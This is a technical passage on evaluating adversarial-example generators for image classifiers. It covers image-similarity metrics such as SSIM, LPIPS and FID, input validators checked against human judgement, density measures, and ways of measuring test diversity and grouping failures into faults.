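MSE depends on the pixel scale, so an MSE of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale becomes 650 on a 0-to-255 scale, while PSNR stays the same. For a single pair of pictures, MSE and PSNR contain the same information, but their averages over several pairs can rank methods differently. If a method changes every pixel by 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale in each of two pictures, its average MSE is 0.0025 and its average PSNR is 26 dB. Another method changes every pixel by 0.1 in one picture and by 0.01 in the other. Its average MSE is about 0.005, twice as high, but its average PSNR is better, at 30 dB.

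The maximum-pixel distance ignores how many pixels have changed, so it can rank two perturbations in the opposite order from the MSE. Turning one black pixel white in a 32 × 32 picture gives the largest possible distance, 1, but an MSE of only 0.001. Changing all 1,024 pixels by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 and an MSE of 0.01.

None of these three measures takes account of how the changes are arranged. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives exactly the same results as randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at each pixel, although the second picture looks much worse. The structural similarity index (SSIM) was designed to capture this difference. It multiplies three comparisons:

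SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)/(μ² + μ′² + c₁) · (2σσ′ + c₂)/(σ² + σ′² + c₂) · (s + c₃)/(σσ′ + c₃)

The first factor compares the mean brightness of the two pictures, μ and μ′. The second compares their contrast, using the standard deviations σ and σ′. The third compares their structure, using the covariance s between the two sets of pixels. The small constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows and averages the results.

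If a window has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, brightening it by 0.1 changes only the first factor, so SSIM is 0.6/0.61 ≈ 0.98, ignoring the constants. Random noise of ±0.1 doubles the variance without changing the mean, which lowers SSIM to about 0.67. This agrees better with what a person would see. Noise lowers SSIM much more in flat areas, which have no structure. With the usual c₂ of 0.0009, noise of only ±0.03 on a plain grey background lowers it to about 0.5.

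LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two pictures by running both through a trained network and adding up the weighted squared differences between their outputs at several layers. The weights come from human judgements of which pictures look alike, and a lower LPIPS means a closer match. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), LPIPS mainly reflects low-level differences such as colour and texture. Its values also depend on the network used. If that network is sensitive to adversarial noise, LPIPS may overstate a change that people barely notice.

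### Inception Score and FID

Two metrics from research on image generators score a set of images as a whole. Both normally use Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The Inception Score uses the probabilities p(y|x) that Inception gives to each label y for a picture x, and their average p(y) over the set:

Inception Score = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

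KL measures how far Inception's label distribution for one picture is from its average distribution over the set. The score is high when Inception is confident about each picture and the labels vary across the set. For example, the score is 2 if Inception is certain that half the pictures show cats and the other half show dogs, but 1 if it gives both labels 50% for every picture. The formula doesn't use the seeds or the true labels, so adversarial noise that makes Inception confidently wrong can raise the score.

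The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures. It fits a bell curve to the features of each set, with means μ and μ′ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ′, and measures the distance between the curves:

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½ )

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the first term is 1 and the second is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, so FID is 2. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike.

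Even when FID is zero, an AE may not resemble its own seed. Suppose a faulty tool takes images of a cat and a dog as seeds and returns each image as the other's AE. The set of AEs is then identical to the set of seeds, so FID is 0, although both perturbations are plainly visible.

FID also depends on the features used to compute it. Multiplying the single feature above by 10 raises FID from 2 to 200. Huang and colleagues used Inception features for colour pictures and features from their own VAE for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. PGD's examples have an FID of about 0.7 on MNIST and 96 on CIFAR-10, but these values come from different features, so their ratio doesn't measure how much more visible the changes are on CIFAR-10. A low FID on MNIST could also mean that pixel noise barely changes the VAE's features. Harel-Canada and colleagues left MNIST out of their measurements of naturalness because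 both of their metrics are tuned to natural photographs.

Even when testers use Inception for every dataset, FID can mislead on pictures unlike those in ImageNet, such as faces, as *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes. FID also depends on the software used to resize pictures. Inception takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, so testers usually have to enlarge CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 photographs. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes research in which different resizing methods gave vastly different FIDs.

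### Why FID needs many pictures

FID is biased for small samples. Two samples from the same source have slightly different means by chance, and squaring turns every such difference into a positive number. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that for N generated pictures

expected FID ≈ true FID + K/N

where K depends on the generator. Using the same N for every generator therefore doesn't make a comparison fair. When they trained two generators with identical architectures, the ranking changed with N. The Inception Score has a similar bias but comes out too low.

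One way to correct for FID's dependence on the sample size N is to compute FID for several sample sizes, fit a straight line against 1/N and read off its value at 1/N = 0. For example, if FID is 12 with 5,000 pictures and 10 with 10,000, the line's slope is 20,000 and the corrected FID is 8.

*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the worst-case bias grows in proportion to d²/n for d features and n samples. It also offers two better estimators, VALE, which extends the extrapolation to cancel further terms of the bias, and RTD, which estimates the terms from separate batches of pictures. With 10,000 ImageNet samples, one version of VALE was about as accurate as Chong and Forsyth's method with 50,000.

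Studies of AEs use far fewer pictures. Huang and colleagues computed FID from 100 seeds, and Harel-Canada and colleagues from suites of 100 pictures. A sample of 100 pictures can vary in at most 99 directions, while Inception has 2,048 features. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that a reliable covariance matrix for those features needs far more than 2,048 samples.

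The size of the bias in these experiments is hard to predict because each altered picture comes from a picture in the other set. If a method changed nothing, FID would be exactly 0 even with 100 pictures. The proofs don't cover this case because they assume that the samples are independent and the reference distribution is known. A tester can check the bias by repeating the measurement with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seeds.

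Other proposals replace the features or the bell curves:

- *GPIC* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, keeps the FID formula but takes features from DINOv2, a more recent network. It cites evidence that the result agrees better with human judgement.
- Yang, Geng and colleagues divide the distance for generated pictures by the distance for real validation pictures, and average this ratio over several feature extractors. Plain FID rates some generators as better than the real validation pictures, although people can still tell their output from real photographs.
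- KID and CMMD use a different distance that doesn't assume bell curves and allows an unbiased estimate. CMMD takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, and KID from Inception. Chong and Forsyth note that KID's estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

FID has no single accepted replacement, and the choice of features still matters greatly. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which features from one network, SimCLRv2, gave almost no correlation with human judgement for any metric. Like FID, these alternatives all compare sets of images, so when every AE has a known seed, comparing each AE with its seed is a more direct way to judge visibility.

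### Agreement with human judgement

Studies of how well these metrics match human judgement appear to contradict each other. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019), 18 people rated 360 altered pictures (12 photographs, six attacks, five strengths) on a scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". SSIM correlated with the average ratings at 0.936, and another metric, MAD, at 0.977.

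*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a study in which people judged whether two pictures looked the same. LPIPS, computed with features from AlexNet, an older image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the visibility of attacks. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS agreed with people better than the L2 norm did.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) concluded from its own behavioural study that pixel norms, SSIM and distances between network features all fail to fit human perception. It also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of which simply followed earlier papers.

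Much of the disagreement probably comes from how widely the distortion varies across each study's pictures. Fezza and colleagues deliberately included everything from invisible changes to severe damage, which almost any sensible metric can distinguish. The study of pixel norms concentrated on small changes, where the differences are harder to judge. The LPIPS result uses the average distance for each attack, which hides errors on individual pictures. A high correlation over a wide range therefore doesn't show that a metric can rank two faint perturbations within the same small ball.

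Metrics also match human judgement less well for changes other than pixel noise. *SCOOTER* (2025) ran a human study of unrestricted AEs, which can alter colours or content and are not confined to a norm ball. Objective metrics gave the highest image-quality scores to the attack that people noticed most. The study then checked 15 metrics that compare a picture with its original. Even for the best metric, the correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3, and it was close to zero for three attacks. The study still found metrics for individual pictures more suitable than distances between sets of pictures.

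Pixel norms can also understate a change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges barely affects these norms but can alter what people see.

### Strength against visibility

A larger change usually makes the network more wrong and is easier to see. In the three-pixel example, changing each pixel by t gives a loss on logits of 3.5t − 0.25. PGD's picture at t = 0.1 has a loss of 0.10 and a PSNR of 20.0 dB. If another tool stopped at t = 0.08, its picture would have a loss of 0.03 and a PSNR of 21.9 dB. A table of results would make PGD look stronger and the other tool's change look less visible, although PGD with r = 0.08 produces the same picture as the other tool.

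HDA makes the same trade-off through the weight it gives to image quality. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found that adding MSE to the search objective lowered FID from 96.4 to 65.7, while adding SSIM lowered it only to 76.3. They chose MSE partly for this reason, but the choice is based on agreement between two metrics. They did not ask people which images looked better.

A tester can't tell from a single pair of numbers for strength and visibility whether one method searches better or just uses a larger change. To find out, the tester can run every method on the same seeds at several radii and plot AE proportion, or average loss over all seeds, against the radius. In the three-pixel example, darkening every pixel by t gives a loss of 1.5t − 0.25. That method's curve lies below PGD's for every t above zero, so it is the worse search method. When two curves cross, the better method depends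 on how large a change the application allows.

A method that looks for the smallest successful change, such as Carlini-Wagner, needs only one run. The tester sorts the seeds by the size of that change and plots the share of seeds broken at or below each size. If a method has no norm ball, the tester can measure the size of the change afterwards.

The horizontal axis can show measures other than maximum-pixel distance. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) limited SSIM instead of a pixel norm. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its attacks succeeded at least about as often as an established norm-based attack and produced images of better perceptual quality. A method that performs poorly on one measure may therefore perform well on another, especially one that its search optimises.

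People's responses can also provide the axis. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers looked at pairs of face photographs and said which one had been altered, or that they were the same. They gave 780 answers at each of three pixel limits (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255). A tester could compare pixel noise with a change of lighting by plotting AE proportion against the share of people who notice the change. Equal pixel distances mean little for that comparison.

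## Measuring whether an adversarial example is valid and likely

A picture can look exactly like its seed and still say little about how a network will perform in use. A tester needs to know whether the picture belongs to the domain the network was built for, whether it keeps the seed's label, and how often anything like it would occur. These properties come apart easily. Suppose the seed is a handwritten 5:

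| Generated picture | In the domain? | Still a 5? | How often it would occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 with faint PGD noise | Yes | Yes | Perhaps never |
| The 5 redrawn until it is a clear 6 | Yes | No | Often |
| The 5 brightened until the page is almost white | No | No | Only with a faulty scanner |
| A 5 with an unusually long tail | Yes | Yes | Now and then |

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the network's labels. A photograph of a car is invalid for a classifier of animals, even though the network will still give it an animal label. A crudely edited photograph of a dog is valid because the dog is still recognisable, however artificial the image looks. Dola and colleagues instead call an input valid if it follows the distribution of the training data. A readable digit on a noisy background can meet Riccio and Tonella's definition but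 fail this one.

### How a validator sets its threshold

Asking people about every picture is slow, so testers use automatic validators, which score each picture and reject those on the wrong side of a threshold. The validator of Dola and colleagues, later named DAIV, is the VAE filter described earlier. Its threshold is the reconstruction probability that best separates real pictures from foreign ones, such as clothing for MNIST or the photographs of CIFAR-10 for SVHN. The foreign dataset should have the same picture size as the real one and no categories in common with it. The F-measure scores each candidate threshold:

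precision = share of the rejected pictures that are foreign

recall = share of the foreign pictures that the validator rejects

F-measure = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For SVHN, the best threshold wrongly rejected 2.4% of the 26,032 test pictures, or about 625, and wrongly accepted 6.19% of the 10,000 foreign photographs, or 619. The validator therefore rejected about 10,006 pictures, of which 9,381 were foreign. Precision, recall and the F-measure are all 0.94. On MNIST, the corresponding error rates were 0.3% and 1.42%, which gives an F-measure of 0.99.

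These scores depend on the share of pictures that are invalid. If a tool generates 1,000 house numbers and only ten are invalid, a validator with the SVHN error rates will reject about 24 valid pictures and nine invalid ones, so nearly three-quarters of its rejections will be mistakes. The error rates are probably also higher on generated pictures, because an altered house number is harder to judge than an untouched one or a photograph of a lorry.

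Ahmed and Courville, in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, criticise using an entirely different dataset as the foreign data. They argue that the cases that matter in practice differ in meaning within a particular context. For a digit reader, letters or half-erased digits would be a more useful test of the threshold than images of shirts.

SelfOracle, the other validator that Riccio and Tonella examined, needs no data from outside the training set. It measures how badly a VAE reconstructs each training picture and fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve over positive numbers, to these errors. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is set so that 1% of the fitted distribution lies above it. This controls how many ordinary pictures the validator rejects, but gives no information about how many invalid ones it accepts.

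### An audit of three testing tools

Dola and colleagues used their validator to check tests generated by DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic for eight networks, four for MNIST and four for SVHN. They ran DeepXplore and DLFuzz from 500 seeds per dataset, and DeepConcolic from a single seed with a 12-hour limit. The validator rejected 42% of the tests on average, including every test from DeepConcolic.

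The share of invalid tests varied widely, even within one tool. On MNIST, DeepXplore's occlusion rule, which covers part of the picture with a patch, produced over 90% invalid tests on all four networks, while its blackout rule produced under 1%. Its lighting rule produced 94% on one network, 63% on another and under 1% on the other two. DLFuzz produced 36% to 46% invalid tests on three MNIST networks, under 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on SVHN.

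The average also depends on how much weight DeepConcolic gets. If each of DeepXplore's three rules, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic count equally, the average is 42%, and DeepConcolic contributes 20 of those percentage points. The other four average 27.5%.

Dola and colleagues also compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests, using neuron coverage and three of the range-based criteria. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. DeepConcolic inflates this figure as well, because it had no valid tests, so all 32 of its comparisons counted. In the published tables, the invalid tests covered at least as much in 27 of 32 comparisons for DeepXplore but only 11 of 32 for DLFuzz. In five of those 11, neither group covered anything.

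The groups could also differ in size, and a larger group usually covers more. In one comparison of equal groups, 100 valid DeepXplore tests covered 69% of a small network's neurons, 100 invalid ones covered 67%, and the two together covered 81%. Dola and colleagues take the rise to 81% as a sign that invalid tests inflate coverage. They don't report how much another 100 valid tests would have added, so some of the rise may come from running more tests.

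To see whether the results depended on the VAE, they repeated the audit with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so computes an image's probability density directly.

| Tests | Rejected with the VAE | Rejected with PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz on MNIST | 36–46% on three networks, under 1% on the fourth | All |
| DLFuzz on SVHN | 9–20% | Over 60% |
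| DeepXplore's blackout rule on MNIST | Under 1% | None |
| DeepConcolic on both | All | All |

On MNIST, both validators had an F-measure of 0.99 for telling digits from clothing. Yet for the fourth network, one accepted almost all of DLFuzz's tests and the other rejected every one. A high F-measure on that task is therefore poor evidence that a validator classifies altered digits correctly. Any published share of invalid tests depends on both the testing tool and the validator.

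### When foreign pictures get a high density

A density threshold works only if unfamiliar pictures get low densities. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that they may not. Comparing likelihoods, the densities that a model assigns to data, could not identify the training set or inputs like it. In the best-known case, a model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs assigns higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to the photographs. The paper's analysis shows that this would happen with one type of model, constant-volume Glow, whatever its parameter values after training. The models studied seemed to capture low-level statistics instead of what a picture shows.

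A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose it describes each picture by 1,000 independent features, which follow a standard normal distribution in the training data. The log density is then

log p = −½ Σ zᵢ² + constant

For a training picture, Σ zᵢ² is close to 1,000. For smoother pictures from outside the training distribution, whose features vary only half as much, the sum is about 250, so their log density is 375 higher than that of a typical training picture. A minimum density threshold can't reject these pictures without also rejecting nearly all the training data.

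The foreign pictures are still easy to recognise as unusual, because the sum for a training picture almost always lies between 860 and 1,140. A typicality test therefore rejects pictures whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (2021) cites work on this idea and on two others. One divides the density by a second model's density, which can cancel the effect of low-level statistics. The other corrects for the picture's complexity, since simple pictures tend to get high densities.

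Dola and colleagues knew about the problem and chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on those datasets don't have it. Their F-measures therefore aren't evidence that the same validator is reliable for a network that classifies CIFAR-10.

An imperfect filter may still be useful. *Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020) found that using information about the data distribution in both testing and retraining beat retraining without it by up to 21.5%. This result concerns the retrained networks, so it doesn't show that the filter judged individual pictures correctly.

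### Validators against human judgement

Riccio and Tonella compared the validators' verdicts with the judgments of 220 people. They used pictures from DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, the feature search of Dunn and colleagues, and DeepJanus, which converts a digit to a line drawing and moves its control points. Each tool produced 100 misclassified pictures for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all intended to show a 5. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 pictures of pizza for ImageNet. Two people judged each picture, and the analysis left out any picture whose validity they disagreed on.

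The study reports that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time and calls this a good match. The detailed counts are much less encouraging. On MNIST, people rejected 19 pictures, and both validators accepted all 19. DAIV rejected 138 pictures and SelfOracle rejected 60, and people had accepted every one of them. Pooling the pictures from all the tools, a validator that accepted everything would have done at least as well as either:

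| Dataset | Pictures judged | Accuracy of DAIV | Accuracy of SelfOracle | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 478 | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN | 366 | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 70 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

MNIST digits have a completely black background. Faint noise there worsens the VAE's reconstruction even though anyone can still read the digit, so the validators reject too many of these images. They also accept some images that nobody can read, because DeepXplore's lighting rule turned some digits almost entirely white or black, and a VAE can probably reconstruct a nearly blank image easily.

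On ImageNet, both validators accepted every picture, including six that people rejected. Riccio and Tonella suggest that the VAE had learned so many low-level features from the photographs that it could reconstruct almost any picture, even an incoherent patchwork. They propose also training validators on slightly noisy pictures and adding information about meaning, possibly from people.

In this study, DAIV accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's MNIST pictures, whereas people accepted all 99 pictures on which they agreed. Many of the 42% judged invalid in the earlier audit may therefore be readable digits on noisy backgrounds. The human study did not include DeepConcolic, so it provides no check on that tool's score of 100% invalid.

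The human figures also have a weakness, because the two judges agreed about validity for only 68% to 76% of each tool's SVHN pictures. DLFuzz's score of 96% valid counts only the 73 pictures on which they agreed, 70 of which they judged valid. If validity requires a label that people can give with confidence, the pictures on which the judges disagreed are arguably invalid, and DLFuzz's score falls to 70%.

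### Valid pictures that change their label

Neither validator checks whether a picture has kept its label. People did, and the results put the tools in a very different order:

| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: valid pictures that kept the label | SVHN: valid | SVHN: valid pictures that kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
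| Dunn and colleagues | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Both validators accepted all of SINVAD's house-number images, and people judged 90% of them valid. But only about 8% were valid and still showed a 5, so the network may have classified many of the other "failures" correctly.

This result is predictable because SINVAD searches for images to which the network gives a low score for "5", and redrawing the digit as a 6 is a very effective way to lower that score. DeepXplore and DLFuzz can change only pixels, which makes it harder for them to turn one digit into another.

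Riccio and Tonella attribute SINVAD's poor results to the lack of a limit on the values inside its generator. Dunn and colleagues' tool keeps these values within the range seen in training. This difference could explain why SINVAD did worse than their tool on SVHN, but on MNIST SINVAD did slightly better.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* runs the same genetic algorithm on three kinds of generator, so differences between search algorithms don't affect the comparison. Each generator supplied 100 seeds, and the search used a seed only if the network classified it correctly. The search altered the latent features of 25 images at a time for up to 250 rounds and stopped at the first wrong label. For the larger of two mutation sizes, the table gives the number of failures, the number of those that people judged valid, and the number of valid ones that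 had also kept their label.

| Dataset | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

On SVHN, the diffusion model produced the most failures and the fewest genuine errors. For pizzas, the GAN found the most failures, but the diffusion model found more genuine errors. According to the benchmark's text, the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts of 37 and 5 give a ratio of about seven.

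The diffusion model was also the only generator that started from Stable Diffusion, a large model already trained on other images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

Smaller mutations can reveal more genuine errors even when they produce fewer failures. On SVHN, the diffusion model produced 66 failures with the smaller mutation size and 95 with the larger, but 15 of the 66 were valid and kept their label, compared with four of the 95. On CIFAR-10, the larger size revealed more genuine errors, 37 compared with 29. The benchmark found no clear evidence that larger mutations generally make inputs less valid or less likely to keep their label.

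The benchmark's validity percentages can't be compared with those of Riccio and Tonella, because the two studies treat disagreement between judges differently. The benchmark divides by all failures, so an image the judges disagree on lowers the generator's percentage. The earlier study excludes such images from the calculation.

Similarity checks don't solve the label problem when the original picture also comes from a generator, because a close copy of an unreadable original will be unreadable too. Merabishvili and colleagues screened their pictures by the network's confidence and required an SSIM of 0.95 with the generated original, but people still rejected 14 of the 25 MNIST pictures made without truncation.

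In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) try to automate the judgement about labels. Their tool, Detect, changes one latent feature at a time and uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to classify the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If the network has to detect glasses, removing them should change its prediction, but raising the eyebrows shouldn't. Detect reports a failure when an irrelevant change causes a large change in the network's score.

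Detect depends on the generator keeping its features separate, but even the best available latent space does this only partly. Changing the glasses can slightly alter the eyebrows too, and the tool then treats the whole change as relevant. The vision-language model can also be wrong, so a tester would still want people to check a sample of its answers.

### Density as a measure of how likely a picture is

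Users may never encounter a particular image, even if it is valid and has the right label. Testers often use density to measure how likely an input is, for example by averaging the kernel density estimate over a method's seeds. A higher average is supposed to mean that the errors lie in more heavily used parts of the input space.

A density value has meaning only within the latent space that produced it. If we multiply each of eight latent features by 10, every density falls by a factor of 100 million, although the pictures and their ranking by density stay the same. A density of 0.02 from one encoder therefore can't be compared with 0.5 from another. The share of ordinary test pictures with a lower density than the seed is a better measure to report because rescaling doesn't affect it.

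Other transformations of the latent space can even change how pictures rank by density. Suppose a single feature z follows a standard normal distribution, and one picture has z = 0, where the density is 0.40, while another has z = 2, where it is 0.05. Replacing each value with its percentile loses no information and moves the two pictures to the 50th and 98th percentiles. Percentiles are spread evenly, so every picture now has the same density. An encoder that stretches some regions and squeezes others can similarly make a common kind of picture look rare.

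The encoder also determines which images count as similar. In Huang and colleagues' latent space for SVHN, neighbouring pictures may share a colour but not a digit. If the encoder drops pixel noise, an adversarial example gets nearly the same density as its seed, so PGD would score about as well as HDA if both started from the same seeds. Density would then measure how a method chooses seeds but not how it changes them.

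How often errors occur near a seed depends on the network's error rate there as well as the seed's density. Suppose one input in 1,000 falls in the ball around seed A, and the network misclassifies one in a million of those inputs. An error there occurs once in a billion inputs. Only one input in 10,000 falls in the ball around seed B, but the network misclassifies one in twelve of them, so an error occurs about once in 120,000 inputs. Errors near B are therefore over 8,000 times as frequent, even though inputs fall near A ten times as often.

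This calculation needs the share of inputs misclassified under the changes that happen in use. Uniform noise within the ball may not resemble those changes. For a camera, a tester can photograph the same objects repeatedly and see how often the label changes. A tester can also estimate the overall error rate without a density model by using a large sample of labelled pictures from actual use. If the network makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen pictures, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000.

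### Scoring a method with the model it optimises

Dola and colleagues report that their extended version of DeepXplore generates only valid tests. This result was guaranteed because the algorithm saves a picture only if it passes the VAE's threshold, and the evaluation uses the same VAE. They ran PixelCNN++ on the tests from the three existing tools but not on those from their own version. Since the two validators disagreed strongly about DLFuzz, we can't assume that PixelCNN++ would have accepted the new tests.

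A search can also make a validator less reliable by selecting pictures that the validator wrongly accepts. Suppose a tool tries 1,000 pictures, all invalid, and the validator accepts 1% of them. If the tool keeps only the accepted pictures, it will return ten with a validity score of 100%, even though all ten are invalid. A search that follows the gradient of the validator's score can find such mistakes faster than random sampling.

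HDA has the same problem with density, since it uses the same estimate to select its seeds and to score them. A fairer test would fit the model that guides the search on one half of the data and a different kind of model for scoring on the other half. The two models can still make the same errors, particularly if both respond to low-level statistics, so people should also judge a random sample of the results. With 100 pictures per method, the margin of error on the share that are valid and keep their label is at most about ten percentage points. That is small enough to detect a difference as large as the one of about 40 points between SINVAD and DLFuzz on both MNIST and SVHN.

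## Measuring variety, and whether coverage is a measure of quality

If a tester turns 1,000 different seeds into AEs that people agree are valid, the network may still have only one problem. Suppose all the seeds are 4s with nearly closed tops, and the network reads the AEs as 9s. Adding a few dozen of the AEs to the training set might fix the rest. Software testers distinguish a failure, which is a wrong output, from a fault, which is the defect that causes it. One fault can cause many failures. Because a network's faults can't be traced to lines of code, testers have to estimate the number of faults from how much the failures vary.

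### Spread over the predicted classes

The cheapest approach is to look at the labels. Ecologists use Pielou's evenness to measure how evenly the animals in a habitat divide into species, and Harel-Canada and colleagues applied it to the labels that a network predicts. If pₖ is the share of pictures that the network assigns to class k, out of C classes, then

evenness = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln C

where empty classes add nothing to the sum. Suppose 91 of 100 AEs get the label "8" and each of the other nine digits gets one. The 91 contribute 0.086 to the sum and the other nine together contribute 0.414, so evenness is 0.50 / 2.30 ≈ 0.22. Raising C to the power of the evenness gives the number of equally common classes that would have the same score.

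| Predicted labels of 100 AEs | Evenness | Equivalent number of equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in each of ten classes | 1.00 | 10 |
| 50 in each of two classes | 0.30 | 2 |
| 91 in one class, 1 in each of the others | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 100 in one class | 0 | 1 |

The tester should include only the AEs, because a balanced set of 100 correctly classified digits has an evenness of 1 but contains no failures. Counting pairs of true and predicted labels also helps. If the network misclassifies each digit as the next one up (and 9 as 0), the predicted labels are perfectly even, but only 10 of the 90 possible kinds of confusion occur, and evenness over the pairs is 0.51.

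Even when computed over pairs, the measure does not count any variation within a class, so ten near-copies of each of ten seeds can score as well as 100 unrelated pictures.

### Spread among the features

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measured variety from the pictures themselves. They ran each picture through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and recorded a list of its internal features. Each list becomes one row of a matrix V, and the geometric diversity of the set is

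G = det( V Vᵀ )

G is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the rows of V. Two pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square, so G is 1. If the second picture has features (0.9, 0.1), the box is almost flat and G is 0.01, and if the two pictures are identical, G is 0.

One pair of duplicates therefore makes a whole set's score zero, however varied the rest is, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues remove duplicates first. The score is also zero whenever a set has more pictures than features. Since the volume depends on the number of edges, scores can only be compared between sets of the same size.

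Before computing G, they rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. As they describe it, the minimum and maximum come from the set being scored, which could give nearly identical AEs a high G. Suppose two noisy copies of one seed have features (0.50, 0.31) and (0.51, 0.30). Their G is below 0.0001, but rescaling turns them into (0, 1) and (1, 0), and G becomes 1. A tester should instead use the same range for every set, taken from a collection such as the training data.

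To check the measure, Aghababaeyan and colleagues built sets of 100 pictures from one class, then two, and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation of the features also tended to rise, but less steadily. A known weakness of standard deviation is that it can be higher for clumped values than for evenly spread ones. Four pictures with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 on one feature have a standard deviation of 0.50, while four with evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 have 0.37. A third measure, based on how well a set of pictures compresses, hardly changed with the number of classes and took about an hour per set.

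All of these pictures were unaltered. An AE in a small norm ball probably has nearly the same features as its seed, so geometric diversity would mostly measure how varied the seeds are. Two methods that start from the same seeds would then get similar scores, even if one finds many kinds of weakness and the other finds only one.

### Grouping failures into faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also estimated the number of faults directly, by grouping similar mistakes:

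1. Run the network on the training and test data and collect every picture it gets wrong.
2. Describe each picture by its 512 VGG-16 features and its true and predicted labels.
3. Compress these descriptions to fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Group them with HDBSCAN, which treats each dense region as a cluster and leaves isolated points out.
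5. Count each cluster as one fault. A test set detects the fault if it contains at least one picture from the cluster.

One CIFAR-10 network made 2,191 mistakes on the training data and 1,384 on the test data, and these formed 177 clusters.

If the clusters correspond to real faults, training on part of a cluster should correct the network's errors on the rest of it and help less with other clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 networks. They added 85% of a cluster to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. The first network then got about 65% of the remaining pictures right, but only 28% of the pictures in other clusters. (The published average is 66.64%, two points higher than the rows in the table give.) For the second network, the figures were 69% and 30%. This is fairly good evidence that the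 pictures within a large cluster have something in common. Most of the 177 clusters had too few pictures for the test.

The number of clusters depends on the clustering settings. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network and chose the best using two standard scores and their own inspection. To compare two testing methods, we should therefore pool their AEs, cluster them once, and count how many clusters each method reaches with the same number of AEs.

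HDBSCAN left 3% to 9% of the test mistakes out of its clusters as isolated points. This matters little for reliability, because isolated mistakes are probably rare in use, but it matters for security testing, because an attacker can exploit a single mistake.

### Does higher coverage mean more variety?

Coverage may not measure variety, even though a new kind of picture ought to activate new neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both a vehicle and a stop sign gives 100% neuron coverage, so the tester can stop without ever showing the network a vehicle alone, a sign alone or an empty road. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns of activity, and the one in which every neuron is active is enough for full coverage.

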